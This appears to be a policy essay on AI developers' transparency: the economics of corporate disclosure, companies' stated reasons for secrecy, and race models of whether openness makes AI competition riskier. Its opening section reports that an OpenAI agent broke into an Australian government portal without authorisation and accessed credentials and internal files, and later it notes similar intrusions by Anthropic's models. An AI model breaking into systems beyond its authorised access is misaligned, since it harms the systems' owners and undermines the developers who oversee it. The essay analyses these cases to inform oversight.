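OpenAI appears not to have known about the activity for the first 54 days. It says that after the Hugging Face attack it reviewed billions of earlier training and test runs and found the activity there. If so, it had nothing to report in June or July. But nobody at OpenAI noticed an agent breaking into a government system when it happened, and the company might never have looked without the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues' table covers which behaviours a company monitors, but not how long the company takes to notice them. A developer could publish that figure with little effort.

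The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro. Some checking was sensible, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline within five days of receiving the email. For the four weeks before that email, OpenAI knew about a weakness that other intruders might have used, while the portal's owner did not. By comparison, California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have done more to notify the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

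OpenAI's notice was also inaccurate, despite the weeks of checking. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that let a user into a system. Officials repeated this assurance in a briefing for the responsible minister, which described the incident as "low impact". But 19 days after the email, Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the model had accessed both credentials and internal files. An earlier notice that listed what OpenAI had not yet checked would have been more useful.

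OpenAI also sent the email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. Albanese called this way of giving notice unacceptable. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted at a parliamentary hearing that the company's response had not been "good enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026).

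The government was responsible for part of the final 14 days. It had good reason to say nothing until the agency had dealt with the vulnerability, but much less reason once the portal went offline on 15 September. Over the following days, the agency searched its logs and officials briefed ministers. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

Government staff also worried that OpenAI would publish first. The agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to put nothing in the public domain "without mutual agreement". Albanese later complained that the company had taken "way too long" to inform his government, but one of its own agencies had wanted a say over when the public found out.

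OpenAI could still have told the public sooner. In mid-September it disclosed six other incidents. According to news reports cited in a ministerial staffer's email, it had set itself deadlines of six business days to publish cases that were ready for disclosure and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost four weeks before Albanese's announcement.

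## Does competition make companies disclose less?

Competition probably makes AI companies disclose less about how they build their models. Several companies give competition as their reason, and rivals could use much of what they withhold. There is less evidence that competition makes companies hide test results or accidents. For example, OpenAI notified the Australian government late, but the delay kept no information from rivals that they could have copied. Fear of lawsuits, fear of attackers and lack of effort could also explain much of the secrecy, and nobody has collected the data needed to say how much each contributes.

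Economists have studied a more general version of this question since about 1980, mostly by asking what managers will tell investors. In their simplest models, a company discloses nearly everything, even if the news is bad and no law requires it.

### Why silence should look suspicious

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument. Suppose each AI company knows how safe its own model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally common. Outsiders can't see the score, but the company can prove it to them at no cost. Each company wants outsiders to think its model is as safe as possible, so it discloses its score if the score is higher than outsiders would assume if it stayed silent.

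If only companies with a quality above 90 disclose, the silent companies average 45. Outsiders then value each silent company at 45, so every company between 45 and 90 loses by staying silent. Once those companies disclose, the silent ones average 22.5, and everyone above 22.5 wants to disclose too. This continues until only a company with a quality of zero has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains it with students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

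The argument assumes that disclosure is free, that outsiders can trust what a company discloses, that they know the company has the information, and that they think less of a company that says nothing. None of these assumptions fully holds for AI. For instance, a customer who never opens a system card won't think less of a company for not publishing one. If all four assumptions did hold, disclosure laws would be almost unnecessary.

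### What happens when disclosure has a cost

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia changed the first assumption by giving disclosure a fixed cost in his model. That cost might be the expense of producing the information or the harm from rivals using it. For an AI developer, it is whatever the company loses when rivals, litigants or attackers use what it has revealed.

Call this cost c and measure it in the same units as quality. A company of quality q that discloses ends up with q − c. Now let q be the quality at which a company doesn't mind either way. All companies below q stay silent, and outsiders value each of them at the group's average, q/2. So the indifferent company satisfies:

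q − c = q/2, which gives q = 2c.

If disclosure costs 10, companies with quality below 20 stay silent, and outsiders value them at 10. A company of quality 25 gets 15 by disclosing, which is more than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A company of quality 15 would get only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent.

| Disclosure cost | Share of companies that stay silent | How outsiders value a silent company |
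|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically none | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 10 |
| 30 | 60% | 30 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

As the cost of disclosure rises, outsiders can infer less from silence. With a cost of 30, a silent company might have an unsafe model or a better-than-average one. Because some good companies stay silent to protect their secrets, outsiders can't tell them apart from the bad ones. A company of quality 0 that would otherwise be exposed is therefore valued at 30.

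Smith points out that disclosure doesn't change the average valuation in this model, which is 50 regardless of which companies disclose. It only raises the valuations of companies that disclose and lowers those of companies that stay silent. The 40% of companies that disclose each pay a cost of 30, so the industry loses an average of 12 per company and would be better off if every company could commit to silence. The public's interest is different, because a rival may use what it learns from a disclosure to make a better product.

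The cost of disclosure also varies between pieces of information. A recipe for training a model could be worth a lot to a rival, while a list of forbidden uses is worth almost nothing. If we score each piece's cost on the same scale, a company at 50 will disclose anything that costs it less than 25 and withhold the rest. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye calls information proprietary if disclosing it reduces the present value of the company's future cash flows, and uses this distinction to explain why managers disclose selectively. So if competition is why AI companies disclose less, we should expect them to withhold the information rivals can use and publish the rest.

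Companies should also become more open about old secrets. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model, that the cost of disclosing proprietary information could fall over time, which would lead companies to disclose late. For example, a training method may be worth hiding for a year, but not once every rival has found it.

### When outsiders don't know whether the company knows

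Ronald Dye found another reason for silence in 1985, which applies even if disclosure is free. Suppose that 25 of 100 companies have never run a certain safety test and can't prove it. The quality of their models averages 50. Of the 75 companies that ran the test, the 25 with results below 33⅓ keep quiet, and their average is 16⅔. Outsiders can't tell the two silent groups apart, so they value all 50 companies at their combined average of 33⅓. The companies with bad results are overvalued because the other silent companies never ran the test.

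If half of the companies had skipped the test, companies with results below about 41 could hide among them. The cut-off is always below the average of 50, so this model can explain why companies hide poor results but not why they hide good ones. A high disclosure cost can explain both.

Dye's model seems to fit cases where companies don't report how much their training data overlaps with test questions. Readers can't tell whether a company never measured the overlap or measured it and disliked the result. Competition is a poor explanation, because a rival could do little with these figures. Requiring every developer to measure the overlap would help, because outsiders could then infer that a company that didn't report its result disliked it. This requirement would do much less to get a company to reveal its training method.

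### Would more competition mean more secrecy?

Verrecchia assumes that disclosure has a cost. Later economists tried to derive that cost from how rivals behave, but Smith, who surveyed their work, warns that the results differ greatly with the assumptions. A lot depends on whether good news for the company is also good news for its competitors. A developer that finds a cheap way to train models might want to announce its low costs, if it can keep the method secret, because the announcement could discourage others from competing on price. But if it discovers that law firms will pay a lot for AI agents, announcing its revenue would bring rivals into the same market.

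Competition can increase disclosure. Smith describes a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which an established company faces one potential rival. If entry is cheap or the market looks promising, the rival will probably enter anyway, so the company may as well disclose good news to please its investors. The company benefits from secrecy when entry is expensive and the rival is undecided. A company with a secure monopoly has few secrets to protect from rivals, though it also has less need to win customers' trust. These cases don't support a general rule that each extra competitor makes an industry more secretive.

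DeepSeek does not fit easily with the rule that competition reduces disclosure. It competes directly with the large American developers, yet it earned 44% of the points for compute in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, behind only IBM and Writer. According to Wan and colleagues, it disclosed how long the final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided the hardware and how it divided compute among its teams. DeepSeek may have published these details because they made it look efficient. A company that had spent ten times as much on a similar model would have less to gain from publishing its own.

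Evidence from other industries supports the cost model, with exceptions. Smith cites studies showing that companies often redact contracts they must file publicly, and that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and dates. But managers also release more bad news than these models predict. They may want a reputation for honesty, or fear that investors will sue them for staying quiet.

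### What AI companies give as their reasons

The best-known example of a developer citing competition as a reason to disclose less is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave no details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing both the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such models. Readers couldn't tell whether either reason alone would have been enough for OpenAI to withhold these details.

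More recent statements are more specific. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic responded to 27 of their 100 questions by saying that it was withholding proprietary information to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google declined to answer 30 and gave different reasons for different kinds of information.

| What Google withheld | Its reason |
|---|---|
| Compute and model architecture | Competitors could learn trade secrets; attackers could reverse-engineer the model |
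| Sources of training data | Attackers could plant harmful data |
| Total cost of the model | The figure is highly confidential business information |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to report it |
| Some information on distribution and effects | It is hard to measure |

Google wrote that exact compute figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", particularly alongside details of the model's architecture and data. This is believable, because a rival that knew the compute, parameter count and amount of data behind a successful model could avoid some expensive experiments.

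In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which reproduces Google's answers, Google said that it couldn't list its public datasets for security reasons, but it gave no reason for withholding the total size of its training data, the mix of languages, or what it paid for licensed data. The price of a news archive would be of little use to an attacker but very useful to a rival negotiating with the same publisher. Google did disclose the names of its web crawlers and how site owners can keep their pages out of its training data. It lost little by doing so, since site owners can already see the crawlers in their logs.

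A company's stated reason for withholding information isn't always its real one. If it is worried about a copyright suit, it is unlikely to say so in a public document, but it can cite competition or security without embarrassment. Google's answer on compute is better evidence than most because it explains what a rival would learn, and because Google gave other reasons elsewhere. Anthropic's sentence, which it repeated 27 times, is less informative.

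What companies publish also only partly fits the prediction. All 13 companies in the Index publish terms of use and a log of changes to their models, neither of which helps a rival much, while compute and data are among the most opaque areas. But Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba don't name the outside organisations they pay to evaluate risks, and it is hard to see how a rival could use those names. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could make customers more likely to sue, which seems a better explanation for secrecy about risk testing in general.

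### Secrecy since ChatGPT

If competition makes companies disclose less, disclosure should have fallen when AI became a big commercial market. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues looked for environmental information on 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. None of the models released before 2019 came with figures for energy use or emissions. The share that did rose to 10% in 2022, then dropped sharply as companies released more commercial and proprietary models. By the first quarter of 2025, most notable models came with neither direct figures nor enough information to estimate them.

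The timing is consistent with competition reducing disclosure, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Rivals could also use energy figures to estimate a developer's compute. But public interest in AI's energy use was growing over the same years, and developers may have withheld the figures to avoid giving them to critics. The mix of models also changed, which affects the average level of disclosure even if no single developer becomes more secretive. Between 2010 and 2018, when the commercial stakes were much lower, only 17% of the models came with data that outsiders could use to estimate their environmental impact, so weak competition evidently isn't enough to produce openness.

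Luccioni and colleagues also found that customers rarely choose models for their environmental disclosure. They examined usage in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Only one of the 20 most popular models came with direct environmental figures. Models with no environmental disclosure received 84% of usage, and unravelling can't start if customers keep buying from companies that don't disclose.

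### Interviews with companies that sell to government

The most direct evidence about motives comes from smaller companies. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed ten public employees and nine vendors that sell AI products to American state and local governments. They also read 39 copies of the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about a product. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to fill in the form and keeps a public registry of the results.

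Vendors worried that anything they told a government would reach their rivals through freedom-of-information requests. One said that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Another said they wouldn't want to describe their methods because "that's our edge". Vendors also feared that a competitor could work out a product's design from its documentation.

The completed forms mostly show the pattern this fear would produce. The researchers gave 16 of the 39 forms full marks for explaining what the product is for, but gave 22 the lowest mark on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

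Other gaps have little to do with rivals. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although a competitor can't copy a product from its error rate. In 18 of these, the vendor mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. Some vendors left governance questions blank or provided broken links. Many build on larger companies' models and said they didn't know what data had gone into them. This resembles Dye's model, because a city official reading the form can't easily tell whether a vendor doesn't know or would rather not say.

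Competition also gave vendors a reason to fill in the form. They saw it as a chance to advertise, and the same vendor who feared freedom-of-information requests said sharing more had brought better opportunities in state and local government. But vendors mostly advertised benefits, such as a 70 to 90% reduction in the time to write a report. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist at one city said they didn't care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem.

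These vendors are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and the researchers recruited them mainly through the coalition, so they may be more open than most. Their fears may also be exaggerated. Kuehnert and colleagues recorded what vendors expected and didn't look for cases where a rival had used a FactSheet.

### Late documents and the rush to release

In early April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a model card. Google had promised governments that it would report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations, most recently at an AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google told the magazine that the model had been tested before release.

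Google published a six-page card weeks after the launch. The company called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said that a fuller technical report would come with the final version, according to Fortune. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency as companies hurry to release models. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported similar complaints. Google published technical reports only for models that had left the "experimental" stage, so it could decide when its duty to report began, even if many people were already using the model.

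The disclosure-cost model doesn't explain this delay well. A summary of safety tests gives away few trade secrets, and any it does give away would be almost as useful to a rival a few weeks later. Haste is a better explanation. A company that launches after a rival may lose customers, whereas one that publishes its model card late gets some bad press. If haste is the cause, competition is still partly responsible, but the remedy is simpler, because a company could finish the card before the launch without revealing more than it already intended to.

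Meta released Llama 4 the same spring and did not publish a technical report for it. Two cases can't show that companies publish documents later as competition gets stronger, and both companies had other reasons to be slow. A list of the release dates of all frontier models since 2023 and their model cards would be better evidence, and an outsider could compile most of it from public records.

### Lawsuits, attackers and effort

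Copyright suits could account for much of the secrecy about training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one, and a developer that lists its sources may be supplying evidence for another. Wan and colleagues accept that litigation discourages openness about data. But litigation can't explain why companies withhold compute figures, which don't reveal whose books a model was trained on, and it only weakly explains why they hide the size of a dataset. Competition gives companies a reason to withhold information about both data and compute, so it explains more of the pattern, though this doesn't prove that it is the stronger motive for secrecy about data.

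Security is a good reason to withhold some details. An attacker who knows that a developer regularly collects data from a particular website could plant text there. Google says research supports this concern. But companies can often describe a sensitive subject in general terms. Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn the point for it, even though they cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. IBM answered every question about data and compute, but it is a less attractive target than Google, so its openness doesn't prove that Google could safely do the same.

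Effort certainly affects the scores, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't. Some of this gap also reflects willingness. Wan and colleagues compared scores on six questions that a company can answer only with something already public, such as its model weights or terms of use. The gap was much smaller on these questions, with companies that wrote reports averaging 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

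The effort of reporting is a poor explanation for why developers don't disclose their compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute it used and can report the number quickly. Google instead wrote a paragraph explaining why it wouldn't, which took more work than giving the number. Larger companies also have more staff to write reports, but they aren't more open about compute. Excluding the points for naming the compute provider, established technology companies earned 18.8% of the compute points and start-ups earned 21.4%.

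### Companies that disclose anyway

Wan and colleagues think companies disclose different amounts mainly because some give transparency higher priority than others. They disagree that market pressure determines how much a company discloses. IBM, Midjourney and Mistral all face competition, but IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources that go into a model, and the other two earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that current conditions neither force a company to disclose nor prevent it from disclosing nearly everything.

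This is a good argument that companies can be open despite competition, but a weaker one that openness doesn't hurt them commercially, because some companies lose more by disclosing than others. No frontier developer needs IBM's recipe, so IBM has less to lose by disclosing it. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a company is secretive by choice or because disclosure would hurt its business.

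The companies with the most valuable secrets seem to behave alike. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, and all scored between 31 and 46. They disclosed less than the other companies about how they build models and slightly more about how people may use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete closely, got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that these companies share an incentive to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

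Competition for business customers may favour openness. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies about 23. Business customers take on some of a model's risks, so they have good reason to ask about data and testing. IBM's advertising contrasts its models with others trained on pirated data.

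However, three of those four companies also make fairly small models. Amazon, which has more in common with the frontier developers, scored slightly lower than Google. The difference between business and consumer sellers might therefore depend on whether a company's methods are worth copying rather than on who its customers are. One company also told the researchers that this type of transparency was inappropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, so not everyone in that market thinks customers want it.

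A law could make it easier for companies to compete on openness. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can advance competition, because customers make better decisions when they are informed about the products. A company with a safe model would gain more from publishing its test results if buyers could compare them with other companies' results.

### Data that would separate the explanations

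A study of why companies withhold information could start with the 1,300 scores that Wan and colleagues gave, one for each company on each question. Experts who hadn't seen the scores would rate how useful each piece of information is to a rival, a plaintiff and an attacker, and how much work it takes to produce. The study could then test which rating best predicts nondisclosure. If competition is the main cause, usefulness to rivals should predict nondisclosure even among questions that pose no legal or security risk, and most strongly at the companies with the most advanced models. The study would be cheap, but thirteen companies are too few for precise estimates.

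Old models, confidential requests and sudden changes in a company's circumstances would provide further tests. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Main reason for secrecy | Facts about a model that is no longer in use | A request from a recipient bound to secrecy | What should change disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | The company releases them once the methods are out of date | It agrees if it trusts the recipient | It discloses less when a close rival catches up |
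| Copyright suits | It releases the compute but not the data sources | It resists, because a court might obtain the records | It discloses more about data after settling or winning |
| Attackers | It withholds data sources that newer models also use | It agrees if the recipient has good security | It discloses less after an attack |
| Effort | It releases little unless somebody asks | It agrees if answering is easy | It discloses more when a standard form reduces the work |

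The easiest test is probably to ask developers about their old models. A developer that withheld a compute figure in 2023 because of competition should have much less reason to withhold it now. It might still refuse out of worry that the old figure would reveal something about its current methods, so researchers should ask about models whose methods it clearly no longer uses.

Changes over time are harder to interpret because several things usually happen at once. A company whose lead is shrinking may also be facing new lawsuits and hiring fewer people to write documentation. Internal messages in which staff decided what to leave out of a system card would be better evidence than any of these tests, but companies have little reason to publish them. Court cases sometimes make such messages public, and California's suit against OpenAI over what it told the public might do so if it proceeds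 far enough.

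## Can more openness between rivals make a race more dangerous?

In theory, a race can become more dangerous when rivals learn more about each other's abilities. Two developers that discover they are nearly level may both skimp on safety to get ahead. But a developer that discovers it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, so openness can also make a race safer. The argument applies much less to disclosures about safety, although these can backfire in other ways.

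The argument comes from mathematical models, not from observing AI developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to create the first very powerful AI.

### The rules of the race

Each team has a fixed ability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with all values equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

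Suppose one team has ability 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while another has ability 0.7 and chooses 0.4. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the less able team wins by taking more risk, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". A rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own when e = 0.5, and is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

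### When everyone knows everyone's ability

Let d be the leader's lead in ability over the second team, and s the leader's safety level. To overtake the leader, the second team must choose a safety level below s − d, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − d to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake, so it chooses the level at which the two are equal:

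s − d = (1 − e)s, which gives s = d/e.

Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety level is d/e or 1, whichever is smaller. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

When e = 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%. If that leader chose 0.9 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is better for that team than the 0.45 it would get by letting the leader win. A leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe. The most able team always wins in this version of the race, but it takes risks because a close rival could otherwise overtake it.

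### When teams know less

If nobody knows any team's ability, even their own, all n teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But lower safety also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that safety level, again with a maximum of 1.

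If each team knows only its own ability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to the same maximum. For two teams with e = 0.5, this is x/1.5, so a team with ability 0.9 chooses 0.6 and one with ability 0.3 chooses 0.2. The weaker team takes more risk because it is unlikely to win and so has little to lose.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race between two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum ability (μ) | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own ability | If all know everyone's |
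|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but when teams that know their own abilities also learn their rivals', the risk falls in the first row, stays the same in the third, and rises in the other two. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

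Public knowledge of developers' abilities makes close races much more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Suppose that e = 0.5 and the leader's ability is 0.9. If the leader doesn't know its rival's ability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it learns that the rival's ability is 0.85, it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and if it learns that the rival's ability is 0.3, it raises its safety level to 1.

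Whether openness makes the race more dangerous depends partly on μ. When teams know only their own abilities, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means all the other teams are weak too. When teams know everyone's abilities, the winner takes large risks if the two best teams are close in ability. Both situations become less likely as μ rises, but the chance that all teams are weak falls faster.

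Complete ignorance isn't a realistic option for policy. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's frontier developers constantly test their own models and can't forget the results. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where the model doesn't show that openness makes a race more dangerous in general.

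### When the most able team doesn't always win

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. In its model of two states, the one with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. If its score is higher by g, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins 95%. As m rises, luck matters less, and the race approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

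Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state gains less by skimping on precautions. It also changes the effect of openness. In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6. Close rivals that know each other's abilities cut safety because a small gain in score could decide the race, but they quickly become more careful when luck plays a larger part.

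Openness may add little danger in this example. If luck plays no part, the earlier formulas give almost the same risk, about 49.5%, whether or not the rivals know each other's abilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be less decisive early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and more decisive near the end. If that is true of AI, openness about capabilities could become more dangerous as the technology matures. But nobody has a good way to measure how decisive a lead is. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype could convince states that a race is more decisive than it is, leading them to cut precautions for little benefit.

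The paper offers historical examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how many missiles his factories were producing. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, while it had 40 of its own. Accurate information might have slowed the build-up. Openness had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik led the United States, which was close behind, to speed up its own space programme.

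These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers could choose ones that fit. South Africa's nuclear programme is their example of secrecy hiding a small gap, but it fits badly because South Africa was far behind the superpowers in nuclear weapons.

In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. This describes AI poorly, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solved a version in which the loser's precautions affect the outcome, and found that the race was more dangerous. If the two states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's ability, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose in the basic version (unless it would have been completely safe there). This is because each state gets little benefit from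 its own precautions if its rival wins.

### Sharing methods as well as facts

When a developer publishes a training method, rivals learn how capable the developer is and can also use the method themselves. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that if everyone shares algorithms and code, developers will differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the lead.

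The leader then has less room for caution. A less careful developer may overtake it if it needs six more months to finish a safety mechanism, or if its safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing methods would reduce the lead, d. If d fell from 0.4 to 0.1 at e = 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 80%. Sharing could also bring in more teams. In the first row of the table, going from two teams to five raises the risk with public knowledge from 42% to 67%.

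This danger is separate from the danger of learning that a rival is close, and it seems more relevant to open-weight models and detailed technical papers than to system cards. Bostrom thinks it is less serious when information is released long before very advanced AI arrives, because the information would have spread by then anyway.

Sharing also has benefits. It makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, and developers that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to fear losing. In the race model, this means lower enmity (e). If the lead is 0.1, reducing e from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.5. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes can't credibly promise rivals a share in its success.

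A leader could instead share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a pact in which the weaker competitor agrees not to pursue one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it works depends on how far apart the two are.

### Does the argument apply to safety information?

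Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He also welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but could intensify the race.

A shared safety method could help, as a small change to the race model shows. Suppose the method halves the delay that precautions cause, so a team's score is its ability minus half its safety level. The second team must then give up twice as much safety to make up the same lead, and the leader's safety level becomes 2d/e. With d = 0.1 and e = 0.5, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If precautions caused no delay at all, every team would choose complete safety, and knowing its rivals' abilities would make no difference.

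However, a method that reduces the work needed for safety also makes a team faster. If only the leader had it in this example, the leader could be completely safe, because the second team would need a safety level below 0.4 to overtake it and would prefer the 0.5 it gets from the leader's success. If the leader shares the method, it loses part of its advantage, and its safety level falls from 1 to 0.4. This is a reason to doubt that sharing safety techniques is always good, but a much weaker one if the losers can also cause disasters, because then they need the method too.

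#### Test results

Some test results, such as a model's score on a hacking test, mainly show how capable the model is, while others show how well its safeguards work. Rivals can run their own capability tests on a released model, so keeping those scores secret would hide little from them. Most companies publish such scores anyway.

Rivals know less about models that a company uses only internally. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing more about these models. They concede that this could intensify the race, but they consider the risk minimal because regulators and outside evaluators could also oversee developers better. Better oversight doesn't address how rivals would react, and Charnock and colleagues' suggestion of confidential reports for the most sensitive figures is a better answer.

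Companies may also relax their precautions after learning that a rival is careless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 safety frameworks as of October 2025 and found that at least six compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. Such comparisons could let a company weaken its safeguards when a similarly capable rival has weaker ones. OpenAI's framework sets conditions for this, including that the company announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

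The reasoning behind these rules is that one more risky model adds little danger if a similar one is already available. This may sometimes be true when the danger is a terrorist who can easily switch models. It is less convincing for accidents, which become more likely as more people use risky models. Williams and colleagues also point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second such model could double the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that comparisons with competitors could lead the whole industry to weaken its standards.

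More disclosure could make a company more or less likely to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival. A rival's disclosures might confirm that the rival's safeguards are weak. But a company that can't see a rival's safeguards may underestimate them and weaken its own by mistake. Companies could avoid both problems by setting a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on their rivals. Williams and colleagues describe what the rules allow, but no cases where a company has used them. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026.

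#### Accidents

In both models, every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so it would learn nothing from an accident report. Real developers can misjudge their risk. Bostrom suggests that people can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. A report of an accident at one company gives the others some of that feedback, and may lead a developer to add precautions it had wrongly thought unnecessary.

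An accident report can also reveal capabilities. When OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into a government portal, its rivals learned something about what the agent could do. A developer can reveal less by focusing its report on which safeguard failed and how it was fixed, which is also what other developers most need to know.

### Can a leader afford to be careful?

Knowing that one is ahead helps only if the lead is large enough. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the lead is at least 0.5 in a quarter of races, and in those the leader can be completely safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

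The weaker competitor may not accept its position, though. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), another model of races between states, the weaker state holds off on using a risky technology until it catches up, but only if the rivals are moderately hostile or the weaker state isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related 2021 result, that a larger gap between rivals makes a race more dangerous when hostility is high and safer when it is low.

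The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat ability as fixed. In practice, a developer that learns it is behind can raise money, buy more chips or hire its rival's staff, and the leader may then lose its advantage before it has finished its safety work. But a developer that learns it is hopelessly behind might give up. We can't use these models to predict which response is more likely.

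Information about a lead must also be believable. A leader may exaggerate its abilities to discourage rivals, as Khrushchev did, and states find such claims particularly hard to check. Among companies, a trusted evaluator with access to several developers could privately tell one that it has a large lead, and say nothing when the race is close. But developers that knew about this arrangement could infer from the evaluator's silence that nobody was far ahead, and might cut their precautions anyway.

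## Why do rules arrive after the technology?

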